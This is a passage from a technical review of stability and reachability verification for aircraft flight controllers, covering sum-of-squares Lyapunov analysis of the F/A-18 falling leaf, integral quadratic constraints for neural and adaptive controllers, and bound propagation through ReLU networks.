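The matrix form works for any number of variables. Geyer, Tuttas and colleagues (2026) explain in *Sum-of-Squares Stability Verification on Manifolds with Applications in Spacecraft Attitude Control* that a polynomial is a sum of squares if and only if it equals $z^{\mathsf T}Qz$ for some positive semidefinite matrix $Q$, where $z$ is a vector of products of the variables. Matching coefficients gives linear equations for the entries of $Q$. Optimising over positive semidefinite matrices under linear equations is called semidefinite programming, and efficient solvers exist for it.

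The unknowns must enter linearly, but the stability condition contains the product $Vs$. If both are unknown, a standard solver cannot handle it directly. The V-s iteration avoids this by alternating between them. It also needs a way of measuring progress, for which Chakraborty and colleagues use an ellipsoid $p(x) \le \beta$ of fixed shape. With $l(x) = \epsilon|x|^2$ and $\epsilon$ around $10^{-6}$, the steps are:

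1. Hold $V$ fixed and find the largest $c$ for which some multiplier $s_2$ makes $-(c - V)s_2 - (\nabla V\cdot f + l)$ a sum of squares.
2. Hold $V$ and $c$ fixed and find the largest $\beta$ for which some multiplier $s_1$ makes $-(\beta - p)s_1 + (c - V)$ a sum of squares. The ellipsoid then lies inside $\Omega_c$.
3. Hold $c$, $\beta$ and both multipliers fixed and find a new $V$ that satisfies both conditions, with $V - l$ also a sum of squares.
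4. Repeat as long as $\beta$ grows.

In step 1 the unknown $c$ still multiplies $s_2$, so programs commonly search for $c$ by bisection. The iteration starts from the quadratic Lyapunov function of the linearised aircraft model.

In step 3 the old $V$ still satisfies every condition, so the solver could return it unchanged. The usual solvers, however, tend to return a solution well inside the permitted set, which allows $c$ and $\beta$ to increase. Chakraborty and colleagues describe a formal theory of this step as an open question, and the iteration may stop before it reaches the best $V$.

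### The falling leaf

The early F/A-18 Hornet, a US Navy fighter, could enter a dangerous out-of-control motion called the falling leaf. *Applications of Linear and Nonlinear Robustness Analysis Techniques*, an earlier version of the study by Chakraborty, Seiler and Balas, describes the mechanism. Large sideslip, in which the aircraft moves partly sideways through the air, makes it roll and yaw in phase. Together, these rotations pitch the nose up more strongly than the aerodynamic forces can push it down. Roll rate can swing between plus and minus 120 degrees per second, and angle of attack can reach 70 degrees.

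The Navy lost several aircraft this way. In 2001 Boeing and NAVAIR, the Navy's aviation engineering organisation, revised the control law, mainly by feeding sideslip and its rate of change to the ailerons. Aggressive flight tests of the later Super Hornet showed that the new law suppressed the motion. The original law had passed the usual combination of linear analysis and random simulation, so the two laws are a good test of whether another method would have told them apart.

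Gain and phase margins did not favour the revised law. In a 60-degree banked turn with 10 degrees of sideslip, the rudder loop had a gain margin of 34 decibels under both laws, with phase margins of 77 and 76 degrees. The stabilator loop, which controls pitch, had an infinite gain margin and a phase margin of 91 degrees under both. In the aileron loop, the original law looked slightly better, with an infinite gain margin against 27 decibels for the revised law. More advanced linear methods, which vary several uncertainties together, did favour the revised law.

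For the nonlinear comparison, Chakraborty and colleagues used a gentler turn, with a bank angle of 35 degrees, a speed of 350 feet per second and an angle of attack of 20 degrees. The ellipsoid with $\beta = 1$ extends from trim by 10 degrees in sideslip, 25 degrees in angle of attack and 35 degrees per second in roll rate, each measured along its own axis. These distances grow with the square root of $\beta$.

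Two million simulations for each law gave upper bounds on $\beta$, which sets the size of the ellipsoid. Each flight started at a random point on the ellipsoid's surface, and whenever one diverged, the program recorded it and reduced $\beta$ by half a per cent. One divergent flight proves that the ellipsoid is too large, but no number of recoveries proves that it is small enough, because untested starting points always remain. The Lyapunov functions gave the lower bounds.

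| Bound on the largest safe $\beta$ | Original law | Revised law |
|---|---|---|
| Lower, from the linearised Lyapunov function | 0.0051 | 0.0082 |
| Lower, from the V-s iteration with quadratic $V$ | 0.892 | 3.719 |
| Lower, from the V-s iteration with quartic $V$ | 2.006 | 4.299 |
| Upper, from divergent simulations | 2.298 | 5.895 |

For the original law, the linearised function guarantees recovery from a disturbance in angle of attack alone of only 1.8 degrees, compared with 35 degrees for the quartic. An engineer who tried only the linearised function might have concluded that the nonlinear method offered no benefit.

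The quartic and simulation bounds are close enough to settle the comparison for this model. The revised law's lower bound of 4.299 is well above the original law's upper bound of 2.298, so neither more simulations nor a better Lyapunov function could reverse the ranking of the two laws. Chakraborty and colleagues emphasise that the certified volume is about 14 times larger, but each axis of the ellipsoid is only 46 per cent longer, and the volume ratio is large in great part because there are seven dimensions.

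The preprint prints the revised law's upper bound once as 5.836 and elsewhere as 5.895. Its divergent starting state settles the matter. Substituting the entries into the ellipsoid formula, in the order of the model's states, gives about 5.90, and the same check on the original law gives 2.298. (The units printed beside the entries follow a different order.)

### What the F/A-18 certificate covers

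The certificate applies to a set of polynomial equations that approximate a simplified model of the aircraft. Chakraborty and colleagues started with a nine-state model, held airspeed and pitch angle at their trim values, dropped heading, and added one state for the controller, which left seven states. They then fitted cubic polynomials to this model at 60,000 grid points. At 30,000 random points inside each law's outer ellipsoid, the cubic model's rates of change were within 10 per cent of the seven-state model's at 88 per cent of points for the original law and about 90 per cent for the revised law. The Lyapunov proof does not account for the remaining error.

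The polynomial model was fitted over angles of attack within 25 degrees of trim, or roughly $-5$ to 45 degrees, but the certified ellipsoid for the revised law extends from $-32$ to 72 degrees. In simulations from the outer ellipsoid, the polynomial and original models behaved similarly, but both depend on the same aerodynamic data. According to the journal version, *Susceptibility of F/A-18 Flight Controllers to the Falling-Leaf Mode* (Chakraborty, Seiler and Balas, 2011), those data support a reasonable model only between 0 and 60 degrees. There were no data for flight with sideslip, so the model assumes that sideslip has a linear effect on the airframe, although it reaches 40 degrees in the falling leaf.

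Low-degree polynomials can also miss important features of aerodynamic data, as Chakraborty, Seiler and Balas (2010) found in *Nonlinear Region of Attraction Analysis for Flight Control Verification and Validation*, a study of NASA's Generic Transport Model, a 5.5 per cent scale airliner. Their fits missed such features in the lift and pitching-moment data between 15 and 40 degrees angle of attack, so they worked near trim conditions at 2 to 3 degrees.

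More seriously, Chakraborty and colleagues left the actuators out of the F/A-18 study because they respond quickly, which justifies ignoring their lag but not their limits. The stabilator can move only between $-24$ and $+10.5$ degrees, a range of 34.5 degrees. At the printed gains, each degree per second of pitch rate commands 8 degrees of stabilator, so a disturbance of 5 degrees per second would command 40. The certified ellipsoid for the original law includes pitch-rate disturbances of up to 42 degrees per second. Both laws use the same pitch feedback, so under either one the real region of attraction could be much smaller than the certified one.

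The revised law also depends on sideslip and its rate, which no sensor measures directly. The aircraft estimates them from other measurements, while the model supplies them without estimation error.

It is less clear whether the method would have caught the falling leaf before the first accident. The preprint attributes the failure to detect it to a lack of suitable analysis tools, since a simulation model could reproduce the motion, but the journal version calls accurate modelling of the falling leaf an open issue and a significant factor. There was also no agreed minimum for $\beta$, so a value near 2 for the original law alone would probably not have alarmed anyone. The study best supports using the method to compare two designs.

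### An adaptive controller for wing rock

Both control laws in the F/A-18 study had fixed gains. The method also works for an adaptive law if the adaptive parameters are treated as extra states.

*Region of attraction analysis for adaptive control of wing rock system* (Li, Ignatyev and colleagues, 2021) applied this idea to wing rock, a rolling oscillation that some aircraft develop at high angle of attack. *Nonlinear Analysis for Wing Rock System with Adaptive Control*, also by Li, Ignatyev and colleagues, gives a fuller account. Their model is a thin, flat wing that can only roll. It has two motion states, roll angle and roll rate, and five adaptive parameters that multiply polynomial terms and are meant to cancel the unknown aerodynamics. The adaptive law includes sigma modification, a term that continually pulls the parameters towards zero to prevent drift.

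With perfect measurements, the controller can cancel the aerodynamics exactly. Li and colleagues added a measurement error equal to 0.1 times the square of the roll rate, which prevented exact cancellation. The wing remained stable at trim, and the controller still suppressed wing rock after small and moderate initial disturbances. A large initial disturbance, however, grew without limit, which a local stability result would not reveal.

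The analysis fixed a quadratic $V$ in advance and searched only for its largest safe level, to keep the problem easy for the solver. Raising the adaptation rate hardly changed the certified range of roll angle and roll rate, but it widened the range of the adaptive parameters. Stronger sigma modification enlarged the region slightly.

The first result is weak evidence for Li and colleagues' interpretation that faster adaptation makes the system more robust. Their Lyapunov function $V$ divides the parameter term by the adaptation rate, as in the standard proof, so its level sets widen in the parameter directions as the rate increases, even if the aircraft's behaviour does not change. The model also contains no delay or unmodelled dynamics, the usual reasons for limiting the adaptation rate. Since they never adjusted $V$, the true region of attraction could be much larger and follow a different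 trend.

In *A Non-conservative Approach for the Estimation of the Region of Operation*, Fravolini et al. (2015) extended an earlier method for uncertain adaptive systems from quadratic to higher-degree Lyapunov functions. They demonstrated the extended method on the short-period pitching motion of an F-16.

### A controller that reaches its limits

Sum-of-squares analysis can include actuator limits. *SOS-based Stability Verification for Saturated INDI Control of Hybrid-VTOL Aircraft* (Wahby, Schenk and Ducard, 2026) does so for a small uncrewed aircraft that takes off vertically and cruises on a wing. Its pitch controller uses incremental nonlinear dynamic inversion. The controller estimates the current angular acceleration, calculates how much more is needed, and changes the elevon deflection by the corresponding amount, rather than relying on a full aerodynamic model.

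A limit on deflection has corners, which no polynomial can reproduce. But it can be built exactly from two functions of the form $\lambda = \max(0, v)$, the same unit that many neural networks use. Each is equivalent to three polynomial conditions:

$$\lambda \ge 0, \qquad \lambda - v \ge 0, \qquad \lambda(\lambda - v) = 0.$$

The variable $\lambda$ equals either zero or $v$, and the inequalities make it the larger of the two. Sum-of-squares methods can use these conditions directly, so Wahby and colleagues did not have to approximate the limit.

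Their closed loop has five states: pitch rate, pitch acceleration and three filter states in the controller. They first searched for a quartic $V$ that decreases throughout an ellipsoidal region, enlarging the region until the solver failed. They then found the largest level set of $V$ inside the region. The printed parameters imply that, when the filter states are zero, the elevon reaches its 40-degree limit at a pitch rate of 5.2 radians per second, about 300 degrees per second. The certified region extends past this point, so it includes states in which the commanded deflection exceeds the elevon's limit.

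This is an advance over a margin calculation, but the aircraft model makes the task easier than it sounds. With the elevon centred, the model's pitch rate decays with a time constant of about 6 milliseconds, and full deflection can sustain a pitch rate of only about 1.5 radians per second. Saturation is most dangerous when an aircraft needs its controller to remain stable. The modelled aircraft is stable without one, so the certificate mainly rules out problems caused by the controller and its filters.

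The aerodynamics are also linear, at a single trim speed of 20 metres per second, and the controller uses the exact values of the aircraft's inertia and control effectiveness. The model advances in steps of 0.01 seconds, longer than the aircraft's time constant, so the fast part of the modelled motion changes sign at every step instead of decaying smoothly. Wahby and colleagues plan to add errors in control effectiveness and the full nonlinear attitude motion.

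### How large a model the solvers can handle

In 2010 and 2011, Chakraborty and colleagues put the practical limit at about 7 to 10 states, with polynomial models of degree 3 to 5. For the F/A-18, each calculation took between seven and eight hours with a quartic $V$ and about seven minutes with a quadratic $V$.

The reason is the size of $Q$. With cubic dynamics and a quartic $V$, the stability condition has degree 6, so $z$ must contain products of up to three variables. $Q$ then has up to 120 rows for seven states and up to 2,925 for 24 states. With 2,925 rows, it has more than four million independent entries.

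In *On the Practical Implementation of a Sequential Quadratic Programming Algorithm*, Olucak and Cunis (2026) returned to the same seven-state F/A-18 equations. Their method updates $V$ and the multipliers together. At each iteration, it replaces the products of unknowns with a linear approximation around the current guess, solves the resulting semidefinite program, and computes a step size. If a guess violates the conditions, a separate phase searches for one that satisfies them.

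The new method converged in 19 iterations and 52.5 seconds, whereas an alternating method in the same software had not converged after 100 iterations and 277 seconds. Much of the improvement over the original eight hours seems to come from faster computers and solvers, with a further factor of at least five from the algorithm. The comparison is rough because Olucak and Cunis looked for a $V$ close to a chosen safe set instead of maximising the same ellipsoid.

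They also analysed a simulated robot arm with up to 24 states. The largest case took 97 minutes, compared with ten hours for the alternating method. But the dynamics were quadratic approximations, and the problem size corresponds to a quadratic $V$, which the F/A-18 results suggest can be considerably more conservative than a quartic. The limit on problem size has therefore risen most for simple polynomials. Wahby and colleagues cite related methods that have handled hundreds of states, network units and control inputs combined.

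Faster solvers do not guarantee success either. Olucak and Cunis prove convergence only for a sufficiently good starting guess, and the method can fail from a poor one.

### Numerical errors

A semidefinite solver works with rounded numbers and stops when its conditions hold to within a tolerance, so its result may fall slightly short of a proof. Olucak and Cunis accept violations of up to $10^{-6}$, and Wahby and colleagues set their solver's tolerance to $10^{-9}$.

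In the one-state example, with $V = x^2$ and $m = 4$, suppose a solver returns $c = 1.0001$. The smallest eigenvalue of the matrix is then about $-0.0002$, which a loose tolerance would accept. But the claimed region includes $x = 1$, from which the system never returns to the origin. Optimisation makes such errors likely because it increases $c$ until the matrix is barely positive semidefinite.

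Certifying a slightly smaller region solves this problem. At $c = 0.99$ both eigenvalues are positive, and a person can confirm the result in exact fractions. For larger problems, a simple sufficient test is whether the smallest eigenvalue of $Q$ is greater than the largest coefficient error times the number of rows. If it is, small corrections to $Q$ will remove the errors without making any eigenvalue negative. With 120 rows and errors of $10^{-6}$, the smallest eigenvalue must exceed 0.00012.

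Numerical errors are sometimes too large to dismiss. *Nonlinear Trajectory-Based Region of Attraction Estimation for Aircraft Dynamics Analysis* (Lai, Cunis and Burlion, 2021) fitted a quartic Lyapunov function $V$ to thousands of simulated flights of the Generic Transport Model. The fit required every initial state known to diverge to lie outside the estimated region. The solver found no matrix that met all the conditions, and the one it returned had a smallest eigenvalue of about $-0.00005$. Of the 7,225 divergent initial states, 261 fell inside the region. The method does not check that $V$ decreases between the sampled flights, so even an exact solution would not have certified the region. Simulating flights from inside the claimed region can catch errors of this size with little computation.

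## Integral quadratic constraints for loops with networks and adaptation

Sum-of-squares programming needs polynomial equations and only a few states, but a neural controller with two layers of 32 tanh units contains 64 nonpolynomial functions. Integral quadratic constraints avoid representing these functions exactly. The engineer splits the closed loop into a known linear part and a remainder, which may contain activation functions, actuator limits, delays or unmodelled dynamics, and replaces the remainder's equations with inequalities that its input and output signals satisfy. If the loop is stable for every component that satisfies these inequalities, it is stable for the actual remainder.

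### Inequalities in place of equations

The graph of tanh lies between the horizontal axis and the line of slope 1, so it is in the sector from 0 to 1. For an input $v$ and output $w$, this means $w(v-w)\ge 0$. For a general sector from $\alpha$ to $\beta$, the inequality is

$$(w-\alpha v)(\beta v-w)\ge 0.$$

A component with memory, such as an actuator with unknown lag, may satisfy no such inequality at each instant. It may still have a limit on its gain, so that the energy of its output is at most $\beta^2$ times the energy of its input. *Trajectory-based Robustness Analysis for Nonlinear Systems* (2023) writes both cases in the same form,

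$$\int_0^T \begin{pmatrix} v\\ w\end{pmatrix}^{\mathsf T} M\begin{pmatrix} v\\ w\end{pmatrix}dt\ge 0,$$

with a different matrix $M$ for each.

A dynamic constraint filters the signals first, which is useful for a delay, for example. Delaying a sine wave of frequency $\omega$ by $\tau$ seconds changes it by at most $\omega\tau$ times its amplitude, so the delay hardly affects slow signals. A filter can account for this dependence on frequency, whereas a single gain limit has to cover the worst frequency.

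### One neuron and a scalar plant

Take the plant from the earlier examples with a one-neuron controller:

$$\dot x = ax-5w,\qquad w=\tanh x.$$

Let $V=x^2$, and add to $\dot V$ a positive multiple of the sector expression:

$$\dot V+2\lambda w(x-w)=\begin{pmatrix}x&w\end{pmatrix}\begin{pmatrix}2a&\lambda-5\\ \lambda-5&-2\lambda\end{pmatrix}\begin{pmatrix}x\\ w\end{pmatrix}.$$

The added term is never negative, so $\dot V$ is negative if some $\lambda\ge 0$ makes the matrix negative definite. For $a=-1$, choosing $\lambda=5$ makes the matrix diagonal with entries $-2$ and $-10$, which proves stability from every starting state.

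For $a=2$ the top-left entry is 4, so no $\lambda$ works. The test fails because the sector from 0 to 1 includes a dead neuron, $w=0$, and the plant is unstable without its controller. Even with a larger network, an aircraft that is unstable without its neural controller will always fail this test if every neuron has the full sector.

The real loop is stable near trim, where $\tanh x$ is close to $x$ and $\dot x\approx-3x$. To use this, suppose that $|x|\le 2$. The ratio $\tanh x/x$ is then at least 0.482, so the neuron lies in the narrower sector from 0.482 to 1. With $\lambda=6$, the matrix becomes

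$$\begin{pmatrix}-1.78&3.89\\3.89&-12\end{pmatrix},$$

which is negative definite. While $|x|\le2$, $V$ falls, so $x$ never leaves the range in which the sector is valid. The same test succeeds for any limit below 2.46, which is where the true region of attraction ends. With many neurons it is usually less exact, because the inequalities ignore most of the relations between them.

### Yin, Seiler and Arcak's method

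Yin, Seiler and Arcak (2020), in *Stability Analysis using Quadratic Constraints for Systems with Neural Network Controllers*, extend this calculation to feedforward networks with several layers. The controller runs in time steps, so the change in $V$ over one step replaces $\dot V$. With all quantities measured from their trim values, the method is:

1. **Find the trim condition.** Calculate every neuron's input and output there, and centre its sector on that point.
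2. **Limit the neuron inputs.** Assume a limit $\bar v_i$ on the input of each first-layer neuron, and propagate these intervals through the later layers.
3. **Compute local sectors.** For a tanh neuron centred on zero, the sector runs from $\tanh(\bar v_i)/\bar v_i$ to 1.
4. **Solve the matrix inequality.** Find a positive definite matrix $P$ and numbers $\lambda_i\ge0$ such that, for every nonzero combination of the state $x$ and neuron outputs $w$,

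$$x_{k+1}^{\mathsf T}Px_{k+1}-x_k^{\mathsf T}Px_k+\sum_i\lambda_i(w_i-\alpha_iv_i)(\beta_iv_i-w_i)<0.$$

5. **Fit the ellipsoid inside the limits.** If $W_i$ is the row of weights into first-layer neuron $i$, require $W_iP^{-1}W_i^{\mathsf T}\le\bar v_i^2$.

The ellipsoid $x^{\mathsf T}Px\le1$ then lies inside the region of attraction. Any state in the ellipsoid keeps the neurons within their limits, so the sectors are valid, $V$ decreases, and the next state is also in the ellipsoid. This avoids the circular argument that can affect proofs for adaptive networks.

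The next state, the neuron inputs and the command are all linear in $x$ and $w$, so step 4 is a condition on one matrix. The unknowns $P$ and $\lambda_i$ never multiply each other, so a semidefinite solver can find them together, without the alternating search that sum-of-squares analysis needs.

Small assumed limits give narrow sectors but confine the ellipsoid to a small region, while large ones may make the inequality impossible to satisfy. Yin and colleagues suggest trying a range of limits and keeping the one that gives the largest ellipsoid.

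For an uncertain plant, they add the integral quadratic constraint of the uncertain component to the inequality in step 4. $V$ then depends on the states of any filter as well as the aircraft's state. The constraint must hold over every finite time, because the proof adds up the changes in $V$ from the start of the motion. *On Integral Quadratic Constraint Theory and Robust Control of Unmanned Aircraft Systems* develops similar tools for certifying the flight controllers of uncrewed aircraft, including tools for uncertain systems whose characteristics change with time.

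### A pendulum and a car

Yin and colleagues demonstrated the method on two simulated systems. Each had a controller with two layers of 32 tanh units, trained by reinforcement learning.

In the first, the controller balanced a 0.5-metre pendulum with a motor limited to 0.7 newton metres. Gravity's effect on a pendulum varies with $\sin\theta$, so they moved the difference $\theta-\sin\theta$ into the troublesome part. For angles up to 0.73 radians, or 42 degrees, this difference lies in the narrow sector from 0 to 0.087. They also described the motor's torque limit with a sector. The solver found an ellipse of starting states from which the pendulum returns upright.

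The limit on the first-layer inputs was only 0.1, where tanh differs from a straight line by 0.3 per cent. The certificate therefore covers a region in which the first layer is almost linear. Friction also makes the task easier, since a small tilt of the uncontrolled pendulum takes about three quarters of a second to grow by a factor of 2.7.

The second system was a car travelling at 28 metres per second, with four states describing its position and heading relative to the lane. Its steering had a 30-degree limit and an unknown dynamic error with a gain of up to 0.1. The method certified a single ellipsoid for all such errors, which random simulation could not do.

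An uncertainty of 0.1 is small by flight control standards. It covers a loop gain increase of only 0.8 decibels or a phase error of 5.7 degrees, whereas the usual requirement is 6 decibels and 45 degrees. The value of 0.1 was assumed and is not a limit of the method.

### Slope information

A sector constraint does not require a neuron to give the same output each time it receives the same input. If the input is 1 at two successive steps, the sector from 0 to 1 allows an output of 0 at the first step and 1 at the second, although a real tanh neuron gives 0.76 both times. The sector therefore includes gains that can change at any moment, such as the changing spring stiffness that added energy to the earlier oscillator.

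The slope of tanh is also between 0 and 1, and this links its outputs at different times. For a neuron starting from zero, it implies

$$\sum_{k=0}^{N}w_k\bigl[(v_k-w_k)-(v_{k-1}-w_{k-1})\bigr]\ge0$$

for every $N$. The impossible outputs 0 and 1 give a sum of $-1$, so the inequality excludes them. The real neuron gives 0.18. This "off-by-one" constraint is the simplest member of a large family called Zames–Falb multipliers, which compare inputs and outputs over longer intervals.

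In the car example, adding the off-by-one constraint increased the determinant of $P^{-1}$ from $3.2\times10^5$ to $1.1\times10^6$. The certified ellipsoid's volume is proportional to the square root of this determinant, not to the determinant itself as Yin and colleagues state, so the volume grew by a factor of about 1.9 rather than 3.4.

*Linear systems with neural network nonlinearities* (Pauli, Gramlich and colleagues, 2021) analysed the same car and controller with a wider set of multipliers. Its causal multipliers are the off-by-one constraints, and the acausal ones also compare earlier outputs with later inputs. A smaller trace of $P$ generally means a larger ellipsoid.

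| Description of the neurons | Smallest trace of $P$ | Largest workable first-layer limit | Unknowns | Computing time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sectors | 3.84 | 0.67 | 98 | 0.9 s |
| Causal Zames–Falb multipliers | 2.73 | 1.47 | 2,754 | 124 s |
| Acausal Zames–Falb multipliers | 2.70 | 1.51 | 9,442 | 2,095 s |

Slope information clearly helps, but the acausal multipliers took 17 times as long as the causal ones and reduced the trace by only another 1 per cent. Much of the computing time comes from the filters, which add states for every neuron and so enlarge $P$.

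The analysis can also use the fact that all the neurons share the same activation curve, so a neuron with a larger input than another must also have a larger output. Pauli and colleagues tested this on a linearised pendulum controlled by a network with two layers of five neurons. Ordinary Zames–Falb multipliers gave almost no improvement over sectors, but multipliers that used the shared curve certified noticeably larger regions. In their analysis, these latter multipliers require a network without bias terms, because centring biased neurons on their trim values gives each one a different curve.

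Vahedi Noori, Hu and colleagues (2026) derive dynamic constraints for the ReLU, $\max(0,v)$, in *Integral Quadratic Constraints for Repeated ReLU*. Their set includes all the dynamic constraints for general repeated curves with limited slope, plus others specific to the ReLU. They also prove that a longer filter never worsens the resulting bound on a recurrent network's gain.

### What a failed inequality means

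If the solver finds no suitable $P$ and $\lambda_i$, the test is inconclusive, and the loop may still be stable. In Pauli and colleagues' table, for example, a first-layer limit of 1 fails with sector constraints but succeeds with Zames–Falb multipliers for the same car and controller.

*Converse Theorems for Integral Quadratic Constraints* (2019) gives conditions under which the test is exact for linear, time-invariant systems, meaning that it passes if and only if the loop is stable with every uncertainty that satisfies the constraint. Under those conditions, a failed test shows that some permitted component would destabilise the loop, but that component may be nothing like the real one, as in the scalar example, where it was a dead neuron.

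If the analysis fails, an engineer can reduce the region, add slope information or divide the problem into smaller ranges of uncertainty. Searching for a divergent flight in simulation also helps, as it did for the F/A-18.

### Fitting tighter inequalities to a curve

Sectors bound tanh with straight lines, which fit its flat ends poorly. Khalife, Farhood and Garoche (2026), in *Quadratic Characterizations for Reachability Analysis of Neural Networks*, instead fit general quadratic inequalities, whose boundaries can follow the curve of tanh.

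Their program first samples points on and off the curve and solves an optimisation problem to find a quadratic that separates them. A sum-of-squares calculation then checks that the quadratic inequality holds over the whole range. Since tanh is not a polynomial, this check uses polynomial approximations with proven error limits. The final description has nine inequalities and is valid for inputs from $-20$ to 20.

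They tested the new description by using it to estimate the range of outputs that a network can produce from a given set of inputs. Across 27 sizes of random network, two standard tanh inequalities gave average output ranges 39 to 95 per cent wider than the new description. But the new description took much longer to compute with for big networks, needing 378 seconds instead of 18 for one with 40 inputs and six layers of 64 neurons.

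One test used a neural network controller from a study of fixed-wing aircraft. The network has 27 inputs, two layers of 64 neurons and four outputs. The new method's bounds were 6.4 per cent tighter than those of the verification tool NNV and 1.2 per cent tighter than those of another tool, $\alpha$-CROWN, but the new method took 28.5 seconds and $\alpha$-CROWN took 3.6. The bounds give limits on the commands that the network can issue but do not establish that the aircraft is stable under those commands.

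Khalife and colleagues already had an exact description of each unit in a ReLU network, so they concentrated on relations between units and tighter limits on the units' inputs. On ACAS Xu, a set of benchmark networks for airborne collision avoidance, their best method gave output ranges less than a third as wide as NNV's. It took over four minutes per bound, while NNV took about six seconds per network.

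An example with an active car suspension shows more directly how better inequalities can tighten the bound on a closed loop's state. The new description of actuator saturation gave an ellipsoid that the state could not leave. Its volume, calculated from the reported determinants, was about one eleventh of that obtained with a standard sector.

### Why a learning loop is different

All these networks had fixed weights. An adaptive law multiplies signals together, which removes the limit on gain that the method needs. The adaptive part of the scalar controller, taken alone, has input $x$, output $kx$ and $\dot k=10x^2$. Holding $x$ at 1 for one second raises $k$ from 0 to 10, while holding it at 10 for the same time raises $k$ from 0 to 1,000. The gain grows with the input, so no fixed $\beta$ holds for every signal.

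Projection restores a limit on $k$. If it keeps $k$ between 0 and 10, the output $kx$ lies in the sector from 0 to 10. For $a=2$ the matrix inequality still fails, because the sector includes $k=0$. If projection keeps $k$ between 3 and 10, the inequality holds, but a fixed gain of 3 would also stabilise the plant. The sector allows $k$ to change in any way within those limits, so the proof does not use the adaptive law.

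Charles Anderson's group at Colorado State University applied this approach to networks that learn while controlling a plant. In *Robust Reinforcement Learning with Static and Dynamic Stability*, Anderson, Young and colleagues use one constraint for the fixed tanh curve and another for the changing weights. The network works in parallel with a conventional controller. Their later paper, *Robust Reinforcement Learning Control Using Integral Quadratic Constraints for Recurrent Neural Networks* (2007), calculates a range of weights within which the loop stays stable and restricts the learning to that range.

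Knight (2008), in *Stability Analysis of Recurrent Neural Networks with Applications*, illustrates the difficulty using a network with one neuron and two weights, which controls a mass on a spring alongside a conventional controller. The analysis finds boxes of values within which both weights can vary without making the loop unstable. These boxes become very small near the edge of the provably stable region. The best weights may lie there, but if learning moves the weights towards that edge, the computer must solve more and more stability problems for learning to continue.

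Knight's remedy uses information from the stability calculation to bias the learning away from the edge. This reduces the number of calculations, and Knight demonstrated it on a simulated system of several masses with friction. A larger flight controller would still have to solve matrix inequalities in the few seconds available after damage. Repeated moves from one box to another also need a separate check, as does any switching between Lyapunov functions.

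*Recurrent Neural Network Controllers Synthesis with Stability Guarantees for Partially Observed Systems* enforces stability conditions during training by projecting each update of the network onto a permitted set. In numerical experiments, the method learned stabilising controllers from fewer samples than ordinary policy-gradient training. It requires some information about the plant's dynamics.

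### Attempts on adaptive flight controllers

Another approach treats one of the multiplied signals as a varying parameter. For the scalar plant with a reference model, sigma modification and $\tilde k=k-k^*$, the equations are

$$\dot e=-3e-x\tilde k,\qquad \dot{\tilde k}=\gamma xe-\sigma\tilde k-\sigma k^*.$$

They are linear in $e$ and $\tilde k$ if $x$ is treated as a parameter with known limits. Yang, Yucelen and colleagues use this idea to calculate convergence rates, regions of attraction and ultimate bounds for adaptive controllers with sigma modification. But $x$ is part of the aircraft's motion, so any limits on it need a separate proof. Dorobantu, Seiler and Balas instead keep the multiplication and analyze an adaptive pitch controller with sum-of-squares methods.

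In some special cases an adaptive controller becomes exactly linear. Stepanyan and Krishnakumar, in *On the Robustness Properties of M-MRAC*, show that when the command is constant and the law adapts only the gain on that command, adaptation is integral control. With an adaptation gain of 10,000, their first-order example has a phase margin of 1.15 degrees at 100 radians per second, so it can tolerate a delay of only 0.0002 seconds. Feeding the tracking error back into the reference model raises the phase margin to about 77 degrees.

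In *Robustness Analysis of an L1 Adaptive Controller*, Seiler, Dorobantu and Balas explain that a controller flown on NASA's Generic Transport Model was close to linear by design. Its state predictor, adaptive law and control law were all essentially linear, apart from details such as actuator limits and a scheduled gain, so ordinary margins applied in most flight conditions. Its designers had met NASA's requirement to tolerate 60 milliseconds of extra delay, but the elevator command still oscillated at 1.4 to 2 hertz on the first flight test in September 2009.

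The design model assumed an elevator actuator with a bandwidth of 10 hertz and no delay. The updated model had a bandwidth of 5 hertz and 10 milliseconds of delay, and these two changes together add about 25 milliseconds of delay at 2 hertz. The original model of the radio link was also inaccurate. Engineers redesigned the controller with the updated models, and it flew successfully in March and June 2010.

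## Reachability analysis of neural controllers

A stability certificate describes the states from which an aircraft returns to trim. Engineers can use reachability analysis to check more specific requirements, such as keeping the nose at or below 20 degrees for the five seconds after a gust. The analysis computes the reachable set, which contains every state the closed loop can reach from given starting states and disturbances. If this set contains no forbidden state, the requirement holds for the model.

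When a neural network controls an aircraft with nonlinear dynamics, tools can rarely compute the exact reachable set, so they compute an over-approximation, a larger set that contains it. If the larger set avoids the forbidden states, the requirement is proved. If it overlaps them, the result is inconclusive, because the aircraft may never reach the states in the overlap.

### One step through a two-neuron network

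Consider a system that moves in time steps, with a network of two ReLU units as its controller:

$$x^+ = 1.2x + u, \qquad u = -\mathrm{ReLU}(x) + \mathrm{ReLU}(-x).$$

Without control, $x$ grows by 20 per cent at each step. The two units together give $u = -x$, so the closed loop is $x^+ = 0.2x$, and one step maps the starting set $[-1, 1]$ to $[-0.2, 0.2]$. Larger networks do not simplify like this, so a verification tool has to propagate the starting set through the units one by one.

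Interval arithmetic gives each quantity its own range. Both ReLU outputs lie between 0 and 1, so $u$ lies between $-1$ and $1$. Adding the range of $1.2x$ gives a next state between $-2.2$ and $2.2$. This range is correct but far too wide, because it allows $x = 1$ together with $u = 1$, although the network's output always opposes $x$.

A linear relaxation keeps the connection between $x$ and $u$. It bounds each unit by straight lines, as Li, Zhong and colleagues (2026) explain in *Bridging Control with Neural Network Verifier alpha-beta-CROWN*, a tutorial on a leading verification tool. For inputs from $-1$ to $1$, $\mathrm{ReLU}(v)$ lies below $(v+1)/2$ and above $\alpha v$, for any slope $\alpha$ between 0 and 1. Substituting these lines gives

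$$x^+ \le 1.2x - \alpha x + \frac{1-x}{2} = (0.7-\alpha)x + 0.5.$$

With $\alpha = 0.5$ the next state is at most 0.7, and by symmetry at least $-0.7$. Choosing $\alpha = 0.7$ removes $x$ from the bound and tightens it to 0.5.

Splitting the starting set at zero removes the remaining error. For $x$ from 0 to 1, the first unit passes its input unchanged and the second is off, so $x^+ = 0.2x$ exactly. The other half works the same way.

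| Method | Limit on $\lvert x\rvert$ after one step | After ten steps |
|---|---|---|
| Intervals | 2.2 | 2,656 |
| Linear relaxation, $\alpha = 0.5$ | 0.7 | 0.028 |
| Linear relaxation, $\alpha = 0.7$ | 0.5 | 0.001 |
| Splitting at zero (exact) | 0.2 | 0.0000001 |

### Why errors accumulate

Each step starts from the previous step's over-approximation, so any unreachable states in it lead to more at the next step. In the table, interval arithmetic makes a strongly stable loop look unstable.

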